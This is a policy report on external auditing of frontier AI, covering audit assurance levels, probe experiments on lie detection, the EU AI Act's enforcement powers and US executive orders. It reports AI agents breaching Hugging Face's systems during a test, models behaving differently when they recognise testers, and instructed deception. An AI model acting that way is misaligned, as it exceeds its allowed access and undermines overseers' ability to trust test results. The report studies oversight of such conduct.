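| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and tests of the chips | Very little: for example, that nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

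A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Auditors at this level would notice a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents, or a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, but would miss a dangerous ability that takes skill to elicit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not count this as an audit.

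At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. The auditor in the earlier chatbot example, who reran some of the company's 2,000 tests and interviewed the people behind the release, would be working at roughly this level.

AAL-3 is a much larger step up, because auditors stop assuming that the company is honest. They could examine anything and would review major training runs and releases as they happened. This should expose most concealment, but a very suspicious outsider still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were extreme. AAL-4 is meant for those cases and borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

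Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. "Most advanced" could mean, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They are no more specific because the right level depends on the stakes and the cost. They very roughly estimate the cost of AAL-3 and AAL-4 at several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

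They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, as long as an AAL-2 audit takes, and had some of the access that such an audit involves. But it was there to answer one question about the speed of research, not to audit the company.

### How much access does a particular question need?

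The AALs give auditors more access at each step. Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits and found that whether more access is better depends on what the auditor wants to know.

Each simulated audit uses a "probe", a small neural network that takes information from the audited model and gives a verdict, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers trained the probes on examples with known answers and scored them on new ones. They varied how far each probe's access extended into the model, how many queries it got, and how large it was. They call the probe's size "compute", although it measures the capacity of the auditor's tool, not the computing time an auditor can buy. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

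| Audit task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Probe size (parameters per step of access) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
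| Detect a lie | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

To see whether one resource can replace another, the researchers drew level curves. A level curve joins all the combinations that give the same audit quality, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. For example, an auditor measuring a hiring tool's gap between men and women to within two percentage points might need 100 queries if it sees only the tool's decisions, 60 if it also sees the scores behind them, and 50 if it sees the hidden layers as well. These three combinations lie on the same level curve. Seeing the scores saves 40 queries, but seeing the hidden layers saves only another 10. A developer that wanted to keep its hidden layers private could therefore allow ten more queries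 without making the audit worse.

In the fairness task, which worked similarly, each probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. (A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as "hire" and "reject".) The researchers trained their classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards a large gap and others towards a small one. Larger probes cut the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries cut it by 4 to 10 points if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

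This is to be expected, because the gap is a property of the tool's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. If an auditor simply counts decisions for 50 people from each group, and the tool selects about half of each group, the standard error of the gap is about ten percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many queries.

Access mattered most in the manipulation task, in which a dishonest developer receives a query, runs the model on a different input, and presents the result as the real answer. The researchers chose substitute inputs that changed the model's prediction but left its apparent confidence about the same. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

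Probes that saw only the prediction stayed at about 0.5, however large they were and however many queries they had, so an auditor with only that access could not compensate by making more queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra queries made little difference. Even full access did not guarantee success, since it raised the average to only about 0.69, a figure that includes the smallest query budgets.

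For lie detection, the researchers used recorded conversations from the Liars' Bench dataset. In these, a user asks a language model whether a statement is true, and separate instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

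Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 conversations added about 0.17 for probes without access to any hidden layer and about 0.06 for probes with access to one. Even so, probes with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layer scored slightly lower (0.90) than probes with 100 conversations and one hidden layer (0.92). Probes with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.98. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

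Results varied by model, which the averages don't show. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more conversations could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule based on experiments with one model might therefore be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model was under similar pressure and chose a different answer from its usual one. On the latter, the scores for Llama and Mistral were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, and probes given access to hidden layers did somewhat worse than those given only word probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suspect overfitting,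 in which the extra detail let the probes learn peculiarities of the lies they trained on. An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model might lie, so it should be wary of a detector even if it scores 0.98 on familiar examples.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective. A regulator concerned about discrimination would do well to secure a large number of queries first, while one that doubts whether the developer's answers are genuine needs access to the model's internals.

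The exact trade-offs are much less certain. The researchers had every level of access, knew the right answers, and could train probes on more than a thousand similar models with known fairness gaps. Someone auditing a proprietary model would not have those models. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and the lies came from a benchmark rather than real use. The level curves also show the best of the 64 runs as scored on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance. However, a better probe design might get more out of the same resources.

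The experiments also left out weights, training data, documents and interviews, some of which may matter more than activations. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

### Models that recognise a test, and evidence that the developer picks

An auditor with plenty of access can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when tested. In August 2026, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer apparent AI lab employees more cautiously and to reason longer. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change harder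 to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations will not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both staged tests, which can explore situations that have not come up yet, and samples of real use, which show whether the behaviour in those tests is typical.

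A developer can also spoil a test by training a later model on its questions, even unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. Auditors could plant distinctive "canary" data among the questions and check later whether a model has learned it.

Documents raise a similar problem because the developer usually decides which ones to hand over. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of safety decisions, and in 50 of them staff skipped a required step. An auditor who draws 60 records at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the company picks the 60, it could leave out all 50. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend random samples of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want the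 auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already may.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of what outsiders could and could not examine afterwards. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company.

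They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach went, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would probably have started with some of these excluded questions.

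The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not try to reproduce what it had done. OpenAI told them that the model wasn't available to its own researchers either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

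The original plan was a two-day visit. During that visit and the next, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received a broader set of 1,196, which OpenAI had gathered with a simple search. To check for gaps, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each one's source in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, which suggests a report based on the original two days would have been noticeably worse.

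The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the investigators' description of the general scope and terms of their work. In their published statement, the investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except the passages they marked. One marked passage concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which could well be relevant to why the agents behaved as they did.

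Goyal and colleagues cite the case as an example of how little authority outside investigators have, and call it the only external investigation. That last claim is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues themselves consider the investigation an excellent precedent. OpenAI seems to have been cooperative, but the work could be extended only with its consent.

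Before the report appeared, METR listed what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the list includes running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The three investigators had most of the transcripts and some of the interviews.

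### When a finding expires

Audit findings go out of date as developers change their products. If auditors approve a chatbot on 1 March and engineers connect it to customers' email on 10 March, the finding no longer describes the product, even though the model's weights are the same.

Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates should lapse or drop to a lower level when their assumptions stop holding. Each certificate would list the kinds of change that require a new review and the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. Information security and aviation already have similar rules. Aviation organisations, for example, must seek an amendment to their certificates if a change means they no longer meet the requirements.

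Nobody has agreed on how large a change to an AI system must be before its audit certificate lapses. Developers may update their systems very often, so a certificate that lapsed after every small adjustment would be useless. But if it never lapsed after small adjustments, they could add up until it covered a very different product. Companies could warn auditors of planned changes, and auditors could compare statistical patterns in a model's answers to check that customers are getting the model that was audited. That comparison would not show whether managers had stopped following the release procedure. To check that, auditors would have to review records and conduct interviews again.

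In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) make a broader legal argument for ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests, because static benchmarks are a poor guide to how systems perform in real use. But ongoing evaluation requires ongoing access, which is what developers are most reluctant to give.

### Trade secrets, security and redaction

Developers have good reasons to be reluctant to give auditors access. Even with ordinary black-box access, outsiders have worked out features of a model's design, extracted some of its training data, and trained cheaper models on its answers. Deeper access exposes more, and if the weights leaked, a rival or a hostile state could get the whole model. Developers also can't share some material freely, because privacy law restricts access to some datasets and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

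Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes developers' fears that evaluators who work inside one company could take its secrets to another. One measure under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators as they work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. The ban on simultaneous work seems reasonable, though it would tie up scarce experts. Having employees watch could do more harm, because staff are less likely to speak openly about a safety problem in front of a colleague sent to observe.

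Other industries have ways to share secrets without spreading them widely. In a merger, a "clean team" may study the other company's confidential files while staying out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI auditors, who could work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. Different auditors could examine different parts of the operation so that few people see everything. For material too sensitive to share, an AI system could write a summary, but the auditor would have to trust it, which is harder if the system belongs to the developer.

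Auditors also need to keep their tests confidential, because a developer that can watch them can prepare its next model for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluations of proprietary systems need to protect both sides. One technical approach uses secure enclaves, isolated areas of a chip where a test can run without either side seeing the other's confidential material. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

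Enclaves are less useful to an auditor who needs to talk to people. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that evaluators led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

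The harder disputes are about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This distinction is sound in principle but difficult to apply. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For instance, a new training method might be both a company's main advantage and the reason its model deceives people. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

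A statement of whether the company removed anything important, like the one in the Hugging Face report, is an easy partial remedy. Readers learn that something is missing, but not what. Brundage and colleagues also recommend quick, independent mediation when auditors and developers disagree about access. Mediation could also settle disputes over redaction, provided developers agreed beforehand to accept the outcome.

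## What do competent authorities check under the EU's AI Act?

Private auditors see what a developer agrees to show them, but public authorities in the European Union can demand access under the AI Act. This 2024 law covers companies that sell AI systems or models in the EU, wherever they are based. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

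Who checks an AI system depends on the product. Before a high-risk system such as a hiring tool goes on sale, either its maker or a notified body has to assess it. Once it is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it, much as they do with unsafe toys. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models and many of the products that the models' own developers build on them.

The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them and reduce the risks, but they may do the testing themselves. None of this amounts to a mandatory third-party audit of a frontier developer.

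### Before sale: the maker or a notified body

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. One is AI that works as a safety component in a product already under EU safety law, or that is itself such a product. The other is AI for eight areas of use listed in the Act's Annex III. The wording in *Article 43 conformity assessment* and the Omnibus's new dates give the following rules:

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
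|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face or emotion recognition | The maker, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The seven other listed areas: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

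The Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months and the other by a year. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without any assessment, as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design. If the maker intends it for public authorities, it has to comply by August 2030.

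In the self-assessment described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the maker checks its own quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match the documentation, then signs a declaration. The maker doesn't have to show any of this to outsiders unless an authority later asks for it.

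Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*, a notified body audits the quality system, reads the documentation and gets full access to the training and test data. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run its own. It can ask for the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. It also returns for periodic audits.

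A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for systems in the Annex III areas and up to five for regulated products. The maker needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Changes that the maker planned and documented in advance don't count. This rule is workable for a hiring tool, but it gives makers an incentive to include as many possible changes as they can in the original assessment.

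Under the rule for biometrics, a company that sells emotion-recognition software must go to a notified body if no harmonised standard exists. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a product that meets them counts as meeting the law. Once a complete standard exists and the company follows all of it, the company may assess itself, presumably because a detailed standard leaves less to judgement. The maker's conflict of interest remains, however. As standards improve, fewer systems need an outside assessor, and eventually none of the systems in the eight areas might.

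The Omnibus clarified that adding AI to a regulated product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law allows self-assessment against standards, the manufacturer may still self-assess, provided it also applies standards covering all of the AI requirements.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Each member state appoints a notifying authority, and an organisation that wants to assess AI systems applies to it. The organisation must show that it has competent staff, adequate security and liability insurance. It must be independent of the makers it assesses and of their competitors, and it may not design, sell or advise on such systems. The rule on competitors closes a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited,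 and two months if it is not.

A notified body may assess only the kinds of system its designation covers. The Omnibus added a list of codes to specify these kinds, some for the product and some for the technology. A body that wants to certify software for finding tumours in scans would need the code for medical devices and the code for systems that process images. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents come under a code for emerging technologies.

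To get more assessors quickly, the European Union also let existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, if their earlier approval covered the relevant tests of independence and competence. These bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. This should help with medical devices but will do little for biometrics, which has no older product law of this kind to supply assessors.

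The maker normally chooses and pays the notified body, so notified bodies have the same reason to please clients as other auditors. The Omnibus makes an exception for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, and the maker still pays. This applies to very few systems, mainly biometric tools that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

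### After sale: market surveillance authorities

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities a right to all of the documentation for a high-risk system and to the data sets that the maker used to train, validate and test it, with remote access where appropriate. An authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and has already exhausted the checks it can make with documents and data, or found them insufficient.

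This order protects trade secrets and is probably also efficient, since data often reveal more about a hiring tool than its code does. Article 74 doesn't mention a model's weights by name, but general product-safety law gives authorities access to a product's embedded software when they need it to assess compliance.

The same general law lets authorities inspect premises without warning and buy products under a false name. The second power is useful for AI because an authority that signs up as an ordinary customer gets the version that customers get, and neither the company nor the model has an obvious way to detect the test.

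Suppose a rejected job applicant complains about a hiring tool. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must evaluate whether the tool complies with the Act. It might find that the training data contained hardly any women over 50. It would then order the maker to correct the fault, withdraw the tool or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the maker doesn't act, the authority can ban the tool in its own country and notify the other EU countries. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the ban stands and the other countries must take appropriate measures too.

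The amended text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives authorities two further powers that a private auditor would lack. An authority can overrule a maker who has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk, and fine the maker if the aim was to avoid the rules. It can also demand changes to a system that complies fully but is still dangerous, which an auditor checking against set criteria would have to pass.

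These powers are of little use until the member states have working authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### One model under suspicion

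Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it delegates this work to its AI Office. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

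In the earlier example, a developer's safety team wrote 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons and reported that its model refused every one. Suppose that the model has systemic risk, and that an employee tells the AI Office that the team threw out 300 other requests because the model had answered them.

The AI Office could begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal conversation, or go straight to a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Here the AI Office would want every prompt the team wrote, the model's replies, and the messages in which someone decided to drop the 300. If the company left out the 300 again, that would itself be a breach, and much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

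If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientists. The Act mentions access through APIs (the interfaces that let software query a model) and other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is far more specific. Evaluators may get the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state as it works. They may also get every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which keeps their questions secret.

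On paper, this is close to the white-box access that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-3, their second-highest level of assurance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, supported the broad access powers in the Commission's draft and made seven recommendations for improving the rest. The evaluators wouldn't need most of this access for the 300 requests, because they could put the requests to the model and count the refusals. They would need deeper access to find out whether the model can do worse things once someone has removed its safeguards.

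The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with the company or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. A much stricter rule would currently exclude METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have all recently worked inside frontier developers. The company may object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

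Articles 91 to 93 don't give the AI Office a right to enter a model developer's offices or interview its staff, although the suspicion in this example is about what a few employees decided. The Omnibus gave the AI Office those rights for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, inspectors can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. But the Act's requirements for a chatbot differ from those for the model behind it, and it isn't clear how far an inspection of the chatbot could be used in a case about the model. The safety team may also work in San Francisco, outside the premises inspectors can enter.

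If the evaluation confirms the employee's story, the Commission can act under Article 93. It can require the company to reduce the risk, for example by strengthening its filters, if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The company may offer commitments instead, and if the Commission accepts them and makes them binding, it may take no further action.

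Under Article 93, the Commission apparently needs to evaluate a model before it can order a safety fix, unless it is ready to restrict or withdraw the model. This is because the article's clause on ordering compliance covers the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation, but not the safety duties for models with systemic risk. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market.

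Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

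Refusing to give access carries the same maximum fine as the underlying breach. A company that knows its model is dangerous might still prefer that fine to a public finding, but refusing would also risk its right to sell the model in the EU.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Providers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet the Act's duties. According to the Omnibus's recitals, following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies. The Commission does take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

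The Code goes further than the Act on outside checks. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should have qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security. Signatories should give them enough access, information and time, and should not store or analyse their test questions without permission. After release, signatories should also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards if one exists.

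The tests before release have two exceptions. One lets a signatory skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Roughly, this means the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would raise the risk. The exception is reasonable for a minor update, but the developer decides whether its own model qualifies, partly on the basis of quick tests.

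The other exception applies if the signatory looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few specialist evaluators, this could become a common excuse, though a clear list of qualified groups from the AI Office would make it harder to use.

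The code's first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so by other means. A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories by August 2026, but it does not involve outside evaluators.

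### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool, a confidential whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its labelling rules also became enforceable, with enforcement split between the AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor.

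Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models reportedly got extra questions about their safety duties. In EU competition law, companies may decline to answer a "simple" request but must not answer it falsely. The Omnibus copies that distinction for AI systems, but Article 91, which covers models, does not. It requires the provider to supply the information, so a provider would be unwise to ignore the letter.

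More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

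Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that requests had covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office had apparently found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. This illustrates what legal powers add, because the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had no such powers and could only ask OpenAI for more.

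Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply to models on the EU market, while most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a research model. If the Act doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, the AI Office will miss one of the main things Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. So far, the known enforcement against model providers has consisted of letters. The trade outlet Forkast reported that the AI Office issued no fines in its first 32 days, which is unsurprising given the procedure. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, made the more serious complaint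 that the EU learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

### Can the AI Office do the work?

Before the powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

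METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people, so 36 people could run about fourteen such studies at once if they did nothing else. But they also have to read the replies from more than 30 companies, follow up incidents and prepare cases that will hold up in court. The unit can probably manage one or two deep evaluations at a time, which may be enough to make the threat credible, but it appears too small to inspect every frontier model routinely.

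Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Forkast reported that the AI Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, with applications due in September. But the Omnibus has given the office more AI systems to supervise, including those inside very large online platforms, which already face outside audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" but doesn't commit any money.

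Outside help should make up for some of the shortage. The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission has also sought bids for technical assistance with AI safety, including a contract on evaluating agents. The AI Office still needs someone on staff who knows enough to choose the right experts and notice when their work is poor.

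### Why so few high-risk systems face an outside assessor

Biometrics is the only one of the eight areas in Annex III where a maker may have to use a notified body. Software that marks exams, scores borrowers or helps decide who gets welfare benefits can go on sale without anyone outside the company examining it. The people affected would find it hard to notice a fault, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision. The maker also decides whether its system counts as high-risk.

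The Act's recitals limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, and areas such as hiring and education carry different kinds of risk. The Omnibus adds that the technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. If every hiring tool had needed a certificate in August 2026, makers would have had to wait for a small number of assessors who had no agreed standard to test against. The Commission can later extend compulsory outside assessment to the other seven areas, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

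This is a good argument for waiting, but a weaker one for leaving the date open. Firms train assessors when they expect customers, and makers allowed to assess their own systems have little reason to hire outside assessors, so the Commission could find the same shortage in 2030. It could instead announce a date for one area. Hiring tools would be a sensible choice because they are comparatively easy to audit.

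Compulsory certification might still work poorly, because the maker would choose the assessor and know when the assessment was coming. Unannounced checks on a sample of products already on sale would avoid both problems and need far fewer assessors, but national authorities would need enough staff to carry them out.

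## What do the US executive orders provide in place of mandatory audits?

No US executive order requires AI developers to have an outside body audit them. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report their own test results to the government. President Trump's June 2026 order instead invites them to give the government early access to some models. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but this promise isn't part of any order.

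An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only if the president already has the power to do so, usually under a statute, and a later president can revoke it.

"The executive order" on AI can refer to any of several orders. Biden signed Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, according to the legal database CounselStack. Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, which directs officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) lists further Trump orders on AI education, cybersecurity and technology exports, as well as a December 2025 order that directs agencies to challenge state AI rules, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal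 Register, 2025). Order 14409, on advanced models and cybersecurity, followed on 2 June 2026, and Order 14434, on vocabulary, followed on 29 September.

### Order 14110: compulsory reports

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model with these abilities counted even if its safeguards stopped customers from using those abilities.

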